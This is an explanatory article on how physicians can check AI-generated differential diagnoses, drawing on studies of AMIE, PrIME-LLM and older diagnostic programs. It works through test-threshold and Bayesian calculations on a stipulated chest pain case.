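# Physician review of AI-generated differential diagnoses, from choosing tests to deciding treatment

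## What an AI list of diagnoses is and what it leaves the physician to decide

A differential diagnosis is a list, usually ranked by likelihood, of conditions that could explain a patient's findings (what the patient reports, what the clinician observes on examination, and test results). Physicians make such a list whenever the cause of an illness is not obvious, often without writing it down, and then shorten it with further questions and tests. Computer programs have made these lists since the 1970s. The newest are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. An LLM can write a ranked list of possible diagnoses (an AI list) from a description of a patient in a minute or less. In most settings, a physician still decides what to test for and how to treat the patient.

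For a 58-year-old woman with shortness of breath and a sharp chest pain when she breathes in, an AI might list pneumonia, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), and pericarditis. All three can cause her symptoms, but they need different treatment. Blood thinners, the usual treatment for a pulmonary embolism, don't treat pneumonia and can cause serious bleeding.

Doctors call pain like hers pleuritic, after the pleura, the two-layered membrane between the lungs and the chest wall. Only the outer layer has nerves that sense pain, but many diseases can inflame it. *Pleuritic Chest Pain* (Reamy, Williams and Odom, 2017), a guide for family doctors, lists dozens of causes and advises physicians to consider six dangerous ones first.

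| Condition | What it is | What would raise suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | A clot in an artery of the lung | Sudden onset, swelling of one leg, an earlier clot, a history of cancer |
| Pneumonia | An infection of the lung | Fever, a cough with phlegm, onset over hours or days |
| Pericarditis | Inflammation of the sac around the heart | Pain that worsens lying flat and eases on leaning forward, a recent viral infection |
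| Heart attack | Damage to heart muscle from a blocked artery | Pain that spreads to the shoulders or arms, sweating, nausea |
| Pneumothorax | Air between the lung and the chest wall | Sudden breathlessness, faint breath sounds on one side |
| Aortic dissection | A tear in the wall of the body's main artery | A tearing pain, worst at the start, that spreads to the back |

Pulmonary embolism is the most common of the six, but Reamy and colleagues report it in only 5% to 21% of patients who come to an emergency department with pleuritic pain. Viral infections are a common cause, and the pain from them usually goes away within two to four weeks.

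### How a language model makes the list

An LLM learns to predict the next piece of a text from everything that comes before it. Its training text includes medical writing, so it tends to continue a description of a patient with diagnoses that fit the description. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google model that started as a general model and was trained further on medical questions and answers, medical conversations and summaries of hospital notes. The researchers gave it patients' written histories, which averaged about 1,000 words, and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses for each patient, one per line. The request ended with the opening words of the answer ("The top 10 diagnoses are:"), and the model wrote the rest. One such list began with Sézary syndrome, a rare cancer that affects the blood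 and skin, and went on through eczema and psoriasis to lupus.

The cases were 302 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's list of ten diagnoses included the correct one in 59% of cases and ranked it first in 29%. Physicians working without any help included it on their own lists in 34%. These results come from a 2023 model on unusually hard cases, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would do with the 58-year-old woman.

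Special medical training has since become optional. Google's AMIE, which Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tried out in a Boston clinic (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026), runs on a general-purpose model with no medical fine-tuning. Much of the work now goes into writing the instructions. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the model to infer candidate diagnoses from the evidence in the case, drop any that the case clearly contradicts, look for others it has missed, and repeat this over several rounds. The model then writes its final list of at most ten diagnoses, with the more probable ones first, and adds further examinations that might help.

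Some of this sorting can also happen without appearing in the text. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces the internal computations of one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model identified candidate diagnoses from the reported symptoms and used them to choose follow-up questions, without writing down these steps. So the model can form something like a differential diagnosis internally before it writes any list, though this is only one example. A physician reading the output cannot see these internal steps.

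The model generates its answer afresh each time, so the same description can produce a different list on a second try. The model can also make up facts about the patient. In a pilot for the Google study, it sometimes invented blood values and scans when clinicians asked about ones that were not in the case. McDuff and colleagues therefore cautioned participants in the main study against such questions. Invented or unsupported material is hard to spot by tone. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026) points out that the writing can be fluent and convincing even where the case details do not support it.

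### The programs that came before

The older programs worked from tables that people filled in by hand. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference* (Miller, 2010) describes one of the earliest, which the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople started at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s. Their first version reasoned from the mechanisms of disease, but they dropped it after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings in a case. INTERNIST-1, the version that lasted, used a profile of each disease instead. A contributor typically spent two to four weeks on the literature to write one profile of about 85 findings, and included a finding only if two separate groups had reliably reported it.

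Each finding in a profile carried two numbers. The frequency, from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with the disease have the finding. The "evoking strength", from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding suggests the disease. The two can differ widely. Fever in alcoholic hepatitis, a liver disease, has a frequency of 4 and an evoking strength of 0, because most patients with the disease have a fever, but a fever is no reason to suspect the disease. The difference is smaller for pleuritic pain and pulmonary embolism. Reamy and colleagues report that 66% of patients with an embolism have pleuritic pain, while at most about a fifth of emergency patients with pleuritic pain have an embolism. Physicians can easily confuse these two numbers, as can anyone reading an AI list.

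Entering and running one case on INTERNIST-1 took 60 to 90 minutes. Miller came to think the "Greek Oracle" model, in which the physician submits a case and waits for the answer, was a mistake, because few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard. INTERNIST-1's successor, Quick Medical Reference, answered narrower questions in seconds or minutes. For example, a physician could enter a suspected diagnosis and see which expected findings the patient lacked.

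DXplain, from Massachusetts General Hospital, is the best-known program of this family still in use. Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI* dates its development to 1984, and Proto magazine (2015), which interviewed Edward Hoffer, one of the program's architects, gives 1986 as the year of its first release. DXplain is closer to a weighted table than to a chain of if-then rules, although people often call such programs rule-based. It too has a frequency and an evoking strength for each finding, and it uses them to rank diseases. When two diseases rank closely, it puts the more life-threatening one first, so the list is not ordered purely by likelihood.

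*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DXplain now contains more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 findings. The physician must pick findings from the program's own dictionary, whereas an LLM accepts ordinary prose, but can click on any diagnosis to see the findings that support it. According to the MGH Laboratory of Computer Science's *Using decision support to help explain clinical manifestations of disease*, DXplain also lists what further information to collect and which of the patient's findings would be unusual for the disease.

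*Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* was an early test of DXplain, Quick Medical Reference and two competitors on 105 difficult cases. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a list were relevant, so the physician had many to discard. Feldman and colleagues, who include developers of DXplain, later compared it with early-2024 versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 36 unpublished cases. With laboratory results included, DXplain had the correct diagnosis among its top 25 in 26 cases, ChatGPT in 23 and Gemini in 21. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and both LLM versions are now well out of date.

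One of the diagnoses DXplain missed in that study was an aortic dissection. The patient had had chest pain for three weeks, and the program's table gave a long history too much weight against the diagnosis. The developers could find the faulty entry, but an LLM has no such entry to look up, so when it leaves out a dissection, the physician usually doesn't learn why.

### The decisions that remain

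The physician seeing the woman with chest pain first has to judge whether the list of three diagnoses is complete. It isn't, because heart attack, pneumothorax and aortic dissection are missing. The fault may lie with the model or with the information it was given. If nobody recorded that one of her legs is swollen, or that she had cancer some years ago, no program can take it into account.

The physician also has to judge how probable each entry is, because an AI list ranks diagnoses without giving their probabilities. Pneumonia could be ranked first with a probability of 80% or 30%, and the second entry could be nearly as likely or far less likely. LLMs also handle degrees of certainty poorly in related tasks. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three of them on summarizing and revising 1,200 clinical documents. With ordinary instructions, all three kept the original level of uncertainty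 less than half the time, and they turned roughly two in five of the uncertain statements they retained into definite ones. The study did not test AI lists, but a list is often based on a record, and if a summary has already changed "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", the list will be based on that error.

The physician must then choose a test. When Proto asked whether long lists would lead doctors to order too many tests, Hoffer said that doctors filter the list and do not test for all 12 diseases on it. That seems right as a description of good practice, but filtering takes skill. For a suspected embolism, Reamy and colleagues recommend using a scoring rule based on the patient's history and examination before any blood test or scan.

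Each result changes the list, so the physician also has to decide when to stop testing. Miller points out that diagnosis can take a long time, as new symptoms and results appear, rather than being a one-time matching of a name to a case. Sometimes the treatment is itself the test, and the physician gives a drug to see whether the patient responds as expected for the suspected disease. An LLM's list may therefore be of little use within a few days.

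Deciding whether to treat is separate from deciding what the disease is. A physician may start treating a clot before a scan confirms it if waiting is more dangerous than treating. The builders of the older programs had a practical reason to leave treatment out. Miller estimates that the findings an untreated disease causes stay much the same for decades, while the preferred treatments change every few years, too fast for a table that people maintain by hand. LLMs don't have this limit and will write a treatment plan on request. Even so, The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) credits doctors with better judgment in weighing treatment options.

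Part of that weighing depends on what the patient wants, so somebody has to ask her. She might prefer a scan today to a week of worry, or might accept a small chance of a missed clot to avoid a night in hospital.

### Three arrangements for sharing the work

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review an AI output before it affects the patient. In practice, the phrase covers quite different ways of working.

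In the simplest arrangement, the physician asks the AI for a second opinion. The physician has already seen the patient, chooses what to type in, and can question the answer. In the essay *When you work with intelligent machines*, Bihorac (2026), a physician, asks whether she should tell the machine what she thinks before it answers, and if so, when and how. The AI's opinion may be less useful if she has already given it her own.

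Doctors also have to doubt their own diagnosis before they will consult a program. Hoffer described to Proto a 2013 study in which doctors diagnosed written cases and rated their confidence out of ten. They were right about 55% of the time on the easier cases and 6% of the time on the hard ones, but their confidence only fell from 7.2 to 6.4. Hoffer's solution for doctors too confident to ask was to run DXplain in the background of the medical record, where it could check every visit and alert them.

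In the second arrangement, the clinician forms a view first and the AI comments on it. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) reports that clinics in Nairobi now use an LLM tool this way to check clinicians' notes. Clinicians don't have to remember to ask for the check, but the AI has only the notes to work from.

In the third arrangement, the AI interviews the patient and the physician reviews the result. In Boston, patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointment, and their clinician received the transcript, a summary and the possible diagnoses. The AI chooses most of the questions, and the physician may read its list before meeting the patient, which makes it harder to assess the case independently.

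All three depend on the reviewer, and there are two common worries about reviewers. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, including when it is wrong. A physician who sees pneumonia at the top of the list and prescribes antibiotics without looking at the woman's legs may be showing this bias.

Deskilling is losing an ability by relying on a tool that does the work. After some years of reading AI lists, the same physician might no longer think of pericarditis when the system is down.

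## Checking the list before relying on it

Researchers usually grade AI lists by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries. The 59% and 29% that McDuff and colleagues found for Google's earlier model are its top-10 and top-1 accuracy. The measure is simple and useful for comparing systems, but it is little help in judging whether a particular list is safe to use.

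Top-10 accuracy gives the same credit for a correct diagnosis in ninth place as in first, although a physician may never test for the ninth. Longer lists are also more likely to include the correct diagnosis. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the newsletter writer allenlimd makes both objections to a well-known LLM study, which gave full credit for the correct diagnosis anywhere on a list of any length.

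The measure also ignores every entry except the correct one. If the 58-year-old woman with chest pain turns out to have pneumonia, a list of pneumonia, bronchitis and a strained muscle would have perfect top-1 accuracy, even though it left out the possibility of a life-threatening clot. Some researchers therefore score dangerous omissions separately. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), two dermatology residents judged whether each of the top five diagnoses belonged on the list, and then whether the list had left out a severe or urgent diagnosis recorded for the patient. *ClinDEF* (2025) is harsher and gives a differential diagnosis zero out of ten if it overlooks the most dangerous explanation for the symptoms, such as bleeding around the brain in a patient with a headache.

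Researchers also have to decide what counts as a match. *H-DDx* (2025) notes that they often leave this to another LLM, whose criteria are unwritten and can change with the model or the prompt. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports exact and approximate top-k accuracy, the latter also accepting reasonable alternatives to the true diagnosis. Exact matching, by contrast, can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. On one question in *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of LLMs on Australian clinical policy, no model was marked correct until the researchers supplied a set of options, after which 27 of 28 were. The models may have known the answer and worded it differently, or the options may have made the question easier.

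Most of these tests give the model a finished case description, so they can't show what happens when the interview misses a key symptom.

### The Boston clinic study

The Boston trial of Google's AMIE did include the interview. From April to November 2025, Brodeur and colleagues recruited adults who had booked an urgent care visit (a prompt appointment for a new problem) at a large primary care practice. Of the 114 patients who started a text chat with AMIE, 100 finished it, and the analysis covered the 98 who then had their appointment. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk.

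Eight weeks after the visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's chart, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of the three then looked for that diagnosis on AMIE's list.

| First k entries | Lists with the final diagnosis (of 98) | Top-k accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 56% |
| 2 | 68 | 69% |
| 3 | 73 | 75% |
| 5 | 83 | 85% |
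| 7 | 88 | 90% |
| 10 | 88 | 90% |

In about a third of cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top. A physician who looked only at the first entry would have been wrong nearly half the time. In eight of the 88 cases counted as correct, AMIE named something very close to the final diagnosis but not an exact match. If only exact matches count, the accuracy of the full list falls to 82%.

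No diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. Many urgent care complaints go away by themselves, and the chart then contains only the clinician's best guess. That clinician had usually received AMIE's list before the visit, so some of the agreement may come from AMIE influencing the diagnosis used to grade it. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these 52 patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, but the difference was not statistically significant, and accuracy was still high in the confirmed group.

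The patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Only three of the 98 diagnoses fell under chest pain or palpitations. The 90% is therefore weak evidence about how AMIE would do with the 58-year-old woman, and the study could hardly test whether AMIE's lists leave out dangerous conditions.

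#### How AMIE compared with the clinicians

Brodeur and colleagues also compared AMIE's differential diagnoses and management plans (the tests, treatment and follow-up chosen for a patient) with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, mostly physicians and a few nurse practitioners. Three internists rated each case without knowing which work was whose. They judged the two differential diagnoses equally good in 67 cases, the clinician's better in 18 and AMIE's better in 13. They judged the management plans equally good in 47 cases, the clinician's better in 26 and AMIE's better in 25.

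The raters also marked each item on a five-point scale. The table shows how many of the 98 cases received the top mark. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference, so a smaller value is stronger evidence that the difference is real.

| What the raters judged | AMIE | Clinicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the differential diagnosis | 59 | 66 | 0.6 |
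| Appropriateness of the plan | 64 | 74 | 0.1 |
| Safety of the plan | 86 | 87 | 1.0 |
| Practicality of the plan | 73 | 91 | 0.003 |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | 66 | 86 | 0.004 |

The clinicians clearly did better on practicality and cost. But they also had the patient's record, a conversation with the patient, a physical examination for patients who came in person, and AMIE's transcript and list, while AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues think this difference is partly why AMIE kept more possibilities open and proposed less economical plans.

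The researchers cut the longer list in each case to the length of the shorter one to hide which list was whose. The longer list was usually AMIE's, so the raters often judged only the top of it. The cut removed any weak entries or correct diagnoses further down. The finding of similar quality applies to these shortened lists, not to the full lists clinicians received.

#### Whether anyone read the list

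Clinicians can catch errors in AI output only if it reaches them in time. They returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those surveys they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. For the other 38 visits, nobody knows whether the clinician read either one. Research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it, and Brodeur and colleagues expect a connection to the clinic's record system to help.

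Clinicians who had read the preparation completed 44 surveys. They rated it helpful in 33, somewhat unhelpful in four and somewhat harmful in one. In 25, they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did during the visit. These are impressions, and the study had no comparison group that could show whether patients were better off.

The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but they stepped in three times to speak to patients, once because AMIE had described a past operation as a future one. Patients' attitudes toward AI improved after the chat, although fewer than half agreed that the chatbot would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy.

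AMIE internally estimated how likely each diagnosis was. In an exploratory analysis, its confidence rose during the conversation whether or not it was approaching the correct diagnosis, and its final confidence was no higher when it was right. If a system displays such an estimate, a physician should not use it to decide which lists need checking.

Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes the Boston trial as an initial step at a single center. A randomized study can compare patients seen with and without the AI, which the Boston trial could not do.

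### A much lower score from PrIME-LLM

A few months after the Boston trial ended, another study appeared to show that LLMs were bad at differential diagnosis. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 vignettes (written patient cases) from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case was revealed in stages, with questions on the differential diagnosis, which tests to order, the final diagnosis, how to manage the patient, and miscellaneous topics. The researchers ran every vignette three times per model, and medical students marked the answers against the manual's key.

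Mass General Brigham, the hospital system behind the study, announced that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. But every model failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, according to the summary in 2 Minute Medicine.

Some of the lists in that 80% may still have been useful. The questions asked the model to select all the options that apply, and Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if it missed even one condition or included one that didn't belong. As a hypothetical example, a model that judges each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole question right with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%. It would fail about 83% of such questions despite being right about most of the options.

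The gap is smaller with partial credit, but it remains. In a regression on the scores for individual questions, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on the differential diagnosis than on the final diagnosis. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real hospital patients, using a five-point scale. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.45 for its main diagnosis and 3.08 for its differential, and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.36 and 2.70. LLMs did the scoring in that study, so the exact values deserve some caution, but strict marking probably doesn't fully explain the weaker differentials.

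#### What the PrIME-LLM score measures

The study takes its nickname from a summary score, which Rao and colleagues designed to reward models that do well at every stage. They plot a model's accuracy in the five types of question on five axes of a radar chart, join the points, and divide the area inside by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies are a₁ to a₅ in order around the chart, this works out to:

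PrIME-LLM score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

The models scored between 0.64 and 0.78, which looks worse than their overall accuracy of 81% to 90%, mostly because the formula multiplies accuracies together. A model with 85% accuracy in all five areas would score 0.72, and one with the same average but 50% in one area and about 94% in the other four would score 0.71. Peter Attia, a physician who writes about health research, explains that a gap like this lowers the score, but the formula gives it little weight. The score also ranks the models almost exactly as plain accuracy does. A score of 0.78 therefore doesn't mean that a model was right 78% of the time, and the results for each type of question are more informative.

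#### Why both results can hold

The Boston study counted a list as correct if one particular diagnosis was anywhere on it, whereas PrIME-LLM's failure rate counts a list as failed unless the whole set is right. If the woman described at the start has a pulmonary embolism, the AI list of pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and pericarditis succeeds under the Boston rule but fails under PrIME-LLM's if the answer key also includes heart attack, pneumothorax and aortic dissection. Both verdicts are reasonable, because the first rule measures whether the list contained the answer and the second measures whether it was a sound basis for choosing tests.

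Both studies used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a difference in models is unlikely to explain most of the contrast. AMIE ran on it for the first 50 patients, before the researchers switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash to reduce delays, and it was one of the 21 models in PrIME-LLM. The setup may explain some of the contrast. AMIE had detailed instructions for each phase of the interview and used the model's reasoning mode, while Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off and asked the manual's questions as written.

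Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep their uncertainty and refine the list. Their failure rate can't establish this, because it doesn't separate lists that are too short from lists that are too long. They also tested no clinicians, so the study doesn't show how often physicians would fail under the same rule. Because the vignettes are public, some models may have seen them in training, which would make the results too favorable.

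The 21 models were:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4o, o1, o1-Pro, o3-Mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and 4.5 Opus
- **Google:** Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.0 Flash and 3.0 Pro
- **DeepSeek:** V3 and R1
- **xAI:** Grok 3 and Grok 4

The researchers finished their analysis in December 2025, and newer models have come out since. Each company's later models generally did better than its earlier ones, so the failure rates may well be lower now. The difference between a list that contains the correct diagnosis and a complete list will still matter.

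### A short checking procedure

A physician with a patient waiting doesn't yet know the final diagnosis, so they can't apply either scoring method to the list. But they can check it for the faults that these studies describe. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) turn several of these faults into marking criteria for LLM answers, though they have not yet tested whether different raters would agree. Four checks cover the main faults, but none of these studies tested the four together.

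1. **Which facts did the AI have?** The physician compares the AI's input with the record, the examination and what the patient says in the room. AMIE had no access to records, and in 43 of the 98 chats the raters accepted that it had not covered family history. Two other patients had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss something different from the complaint in their chart. If the woman's swollen leg or past cancer was missing from the input, the physician should add it and ask for a new list.

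2. **Which dangerous conditions are missing?** The physician compares the list with the conditions that nobody should miss for this symptom, taken from a source other than the AI. For pleuritic chest pain, the six in the earlier table will do. A missing condition doesn't always call for a test, but the physician should have a reason for setting it aside. This check deserves the most care, since *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a test of ten models on patient records, found that leaving things out was their main failure.

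3. **Which findings does no entry explain?** The physician goes through the important findings one at a time and asks which diagnosis accounts for each. If the woman describes a tearing pain that spreads to her back, none of the three diagnoses on her list explains it well, and aortic dissection would. An unexplained finding can also come from a second illness or a mistake in the record. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* examined 928 wrong answers from seven older models. The stronger models rarely lacked the medical knowledge, and most of their errors came from ignoring or misreading key clues.

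4. **Is any cited finding absent from the record?** If the AI supports pneumonia by mentioning a fever, the physician checks that someone measured one. Jiang and colleagues count a plausible finding that nobody documented as an unsupported claim, but they allow a reasonable inference if the AI presents it as one. *Synthetic Hospital* found that its models rarely invented findings, so this check will usually turn up nothing. It is still worth doing, because an invented fever could move pneumonia to the top of the list and make the clot look less likely.

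## Choosing tests that tell the candidate diagnoses apart

An AI list can pass all four checks and still lack probabilities. The physician needs at least rough ones to choose a test, because the same blood test can end the search for a clot in one patient and change nothing in another, depending on how likely a clot was beforehand. The physician can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability after a test from the probability before it, and thresholds to judge whether the new probability is high enough to act on.

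### How a result changes a probability

The pretest probability is the probability of a condition before the physician knows a given test result. The post-test probability is the probability once the result is in. Four rates describe how a test performs:

- TPR, the true-positive rate or sensitivity, is the share of people with the disease who test positive.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of people with the disease who test negative. It equals 1 − TPR.
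- TNR, the true-negative rate or specificity, is the share of people without the disease who test negative.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people without the disease who test positive. It equals 1 − TNR.

The likelihood ratio of a test result is the probability of that result if the patient has the disease, divided by its probability if the patient doesn't. It is the true positive rate over the false positive rate for a positive result, and the false negative rate over the true negative rate for a negative one. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.

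post-test odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* (Sox, Stern and colleagues, 1989), a primer on the method, uses the example of an exercise test for coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. The test is positive in 70% of people with the disease and 15% of people without it, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 4.7 and a negative result multiplies them by about 0.35. If a patient's probability of disease is 30% before the test, a positive result raises it to 67%. For a patient with typical angina (chest pain closely linked to exertion), the probability is about 90% before the test, 98% after a positive result and 76% after a negative one. Most physicians would begin treatment at a probability well below 76%, so neither result would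 change their decision to treat that patient. Sox and colleagues advise ordering a test only if its result could change what the physician does.

If the physician treats a diagnosis missing from the AI's list as impossible, its odds are zero, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. No test result could then raise the probability of aortic dissection for the 58-year-old woman with chest pain. It is safer to reserve some probability for conditions the AI left out.

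### When a test is worth doing

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives a method for choosing between leaving a patient alone, testing, and treating straight away. The method needs three values, all in the same units. The units could be life expectancy, money or a measure of what the patient cares about.

- B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, compared with not treating them.
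- H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have it.
- T is the harm of the test itself, such as radiation or a reaction to the dye used in a scan.

Let p be the probability of disease. Compared with leaving the patient alone, treating is worth on average

pB − (1 − p)H

This is zero when p = H/(H + B), which is the treatment threshold. Above it, treating does more good than harm on average. If B and H are equal, the threshold is 50%. Many treatments help the sick more than they harm the healthy, so their thresholds are lower. Sox and colleagues suggest that the threshold for antibiotics in pneumonia may be under 10%.

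If the physician tests first and treats only after a positive result, the average value is

p × TPR × B − (1 − p) × FPR × H − T

The first term is the benefit to sick patients the test finds, and the second is the harm to healthy patients with a false positive. Testing is better than leaving the patient alone when the total is above zero. Solving for p gives

testing threshold = (FPR × H + T) / (FPR × H + TPR × B)

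At high probabilities, the main drawback of testing is that a false negative deprives a sick patient of treatment. Setting the value of testing equal to the value of treating straight away gives a second line:

test-treatment threshold = (TNR × H − T) / (TNR × H + FNR × B)

Above the higher of the two probability thresholds, treating without the test is better. Between the thresholds, the test is worth doing. This range is narrower for a more harmful test, and a sufficiently harmful test is never worth doing.

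*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) derives the same two formulas by comparing a patient's prospects with and without the test result. It traces the reasoning to 1884, when Peirce used a similar calculation to value tornado forecasts.

Physicians' own thresholds often differ from the calculated ones. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) attributes some of the difference to regret. In its model, a physician who would regret missing a disease more than giving an unnecessary treatment starts treating at a lower probability than the formula gives. The paper illustrates this with a decision about a prostate biopsy, but the example is little evidence of how physicians behave in general.

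LLMs may not weigh the two kinds of error reliably either. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four downloadable models the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was high or low. The prompt also stated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. A sound decision-maker would answer "high" more readily as misses became worse, and less readily as false alarms did. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed both of the study's tests for this. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but the physician can easily do this calculation without an AI.

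### The chest pain case in numbers

All the numbers in this example are stipulated. They show how the method works and are not for use with patients.

Suppose the woman's pretest probability of pulmonary embolism is 10% after a history and an examination. The first test is a D-dimer, a blood test for fragments that clots release as they break down. It has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 45%. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.73, for a positive result and 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11, for a negative one. Her pretest odds are 1/9, or about 0.111.

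- After a positive result, her odds are 0.111 × 1.73 ≈ 0.192, a probability of about 16%.
- After a negative result, her odds are 0.111 × 0.111 ≈ 0.012, a probability of about 1.2%.

The second test is a CT scan of the lung arteries with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Let B be 18, H be 2 and T be 0.2.

treatment threshold = 2 / (2 + 18) = 10%

testing threshold = (0.05 × 2 + 0.2) / (0.05 × 2 + 0.9 × 18) = 0.3 / 16.3 ≈ 1.8%

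test-treatment threshold = (0.95 × 2 − 0.2) / (0.95 × 2 + 0.1 × 18) = 1.7 / 3.7 ≈ 46%

The scan is therefore worth doing when the probability of a clot is between about 1.8% and 46%. A negative D-dimer lowers the woman's probability to 1.2%, so the physician stops looking for a clot. A positive one raises it to 16%, so she should have the scan rather than go straight onto blood thinners. Although 16% is above the 10% treatment threshold, that threshold applies only when no further test is available. Sox and colleagues describe such a case, a patient allergic to the dye for the definitive scan. Many physicians said they would start blood thinners for that patient at a probability of 5% to 10%, so the 10% assumed here is plausible.

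Now suppose the physician asks the AI how likely an embolism is in the same woman and accepts its answer of 40%. A negative D-dimer would now leave a probability of about 6.9%, so she would have the scan anyway. A positive one would raise it to about 54%, above the upper line, so by these formulas she would start blood thinners without a scan.

The table shows what each plan would do on average for 1,000 patients like her if the true probability is 10%, so that 100 of them have a clot. The net benefit adds 18 for each clot treated and subtracts 2 for each healthy patient treated and 0.2 for each scan, but subtracts nothing for the D-dimer, which is treated as harmless.

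| Plan | Scans | Patients with a clot treated | Patients without a clot treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan everyone | 1,000 | 90 | 45 | 1,330 |
| D-dimer first, scan if positive | 590 | 85.5 | 24.8 | 1,372 |
| D-dimer first, treat if positive, scan if negative (the plan based on 40%) | 410 | 99.5 | 515.3 | 679 |

Under the plan based on 40%, physicians find nearly every clot, but they also give blood thinners to more than half of the patients who don't have one, and the net benefit falls by half. A cautious physician might still scan these patients before treating them. In that case the false 40% does less harm, but everyone has a scan and the D-dimer serves no purpose.

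The first two plans are close, and the D-dimer is worth doing first mainly because it spares 410 patients a scan. Böttcher and Felder show that if the physician treats only patients who test positive on both tests, the order of the tests affects only how much testing patients go through, not who gets treated. This favors starting with a test that is cheap and harmless or one that is seldom positive. The D-dimer is a good first test because it is cheap and harmless, even though it is often positive.

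The physician needs only a rough estimate of the pretest probability. With these values, a negative D-dimer ends the search if the pretest probability is below about 14%. Between about 14% and 33%, the patient needs the scan whatever the D-dimer shows, so the blood test is pointless. Above about 33%, a positive result leads straight to treatment. Estimating 5% instead of 10% would therefore not change the plan, but estimating 20% would.

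### Separating rivals

So far, the calculation has compared embolism with everything else. The AI list has particular rivals on it, and a test that raises the probability of one diagnosis may do the same for another. Suppose the D-dimer is positive in 95% of embolisms and 80% of pneumonias. To compare the two diagnoses, the physician divides one rate by the other:

0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2

If pneumonia was four times as likely as embolism before the test, it is still about 3.4 times as likely after a positive result. The physician may think this result confirms a suspected clot, but it barely helps distinguish embolism from pneumonia. A negative result, which occurs in 5% of embolisms and 20% of pneumonias, divides the odds of embolism relative to pneumonia by four. If the CT scan is wrongly positive in 5% of pneumonias, a positive scan multiplies those odds by 18.

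When a list has several entries, it helps to have one measure of how much a test would narrow it. Expected information gain is the average fall in uncertainty, with uncertainty measured as entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

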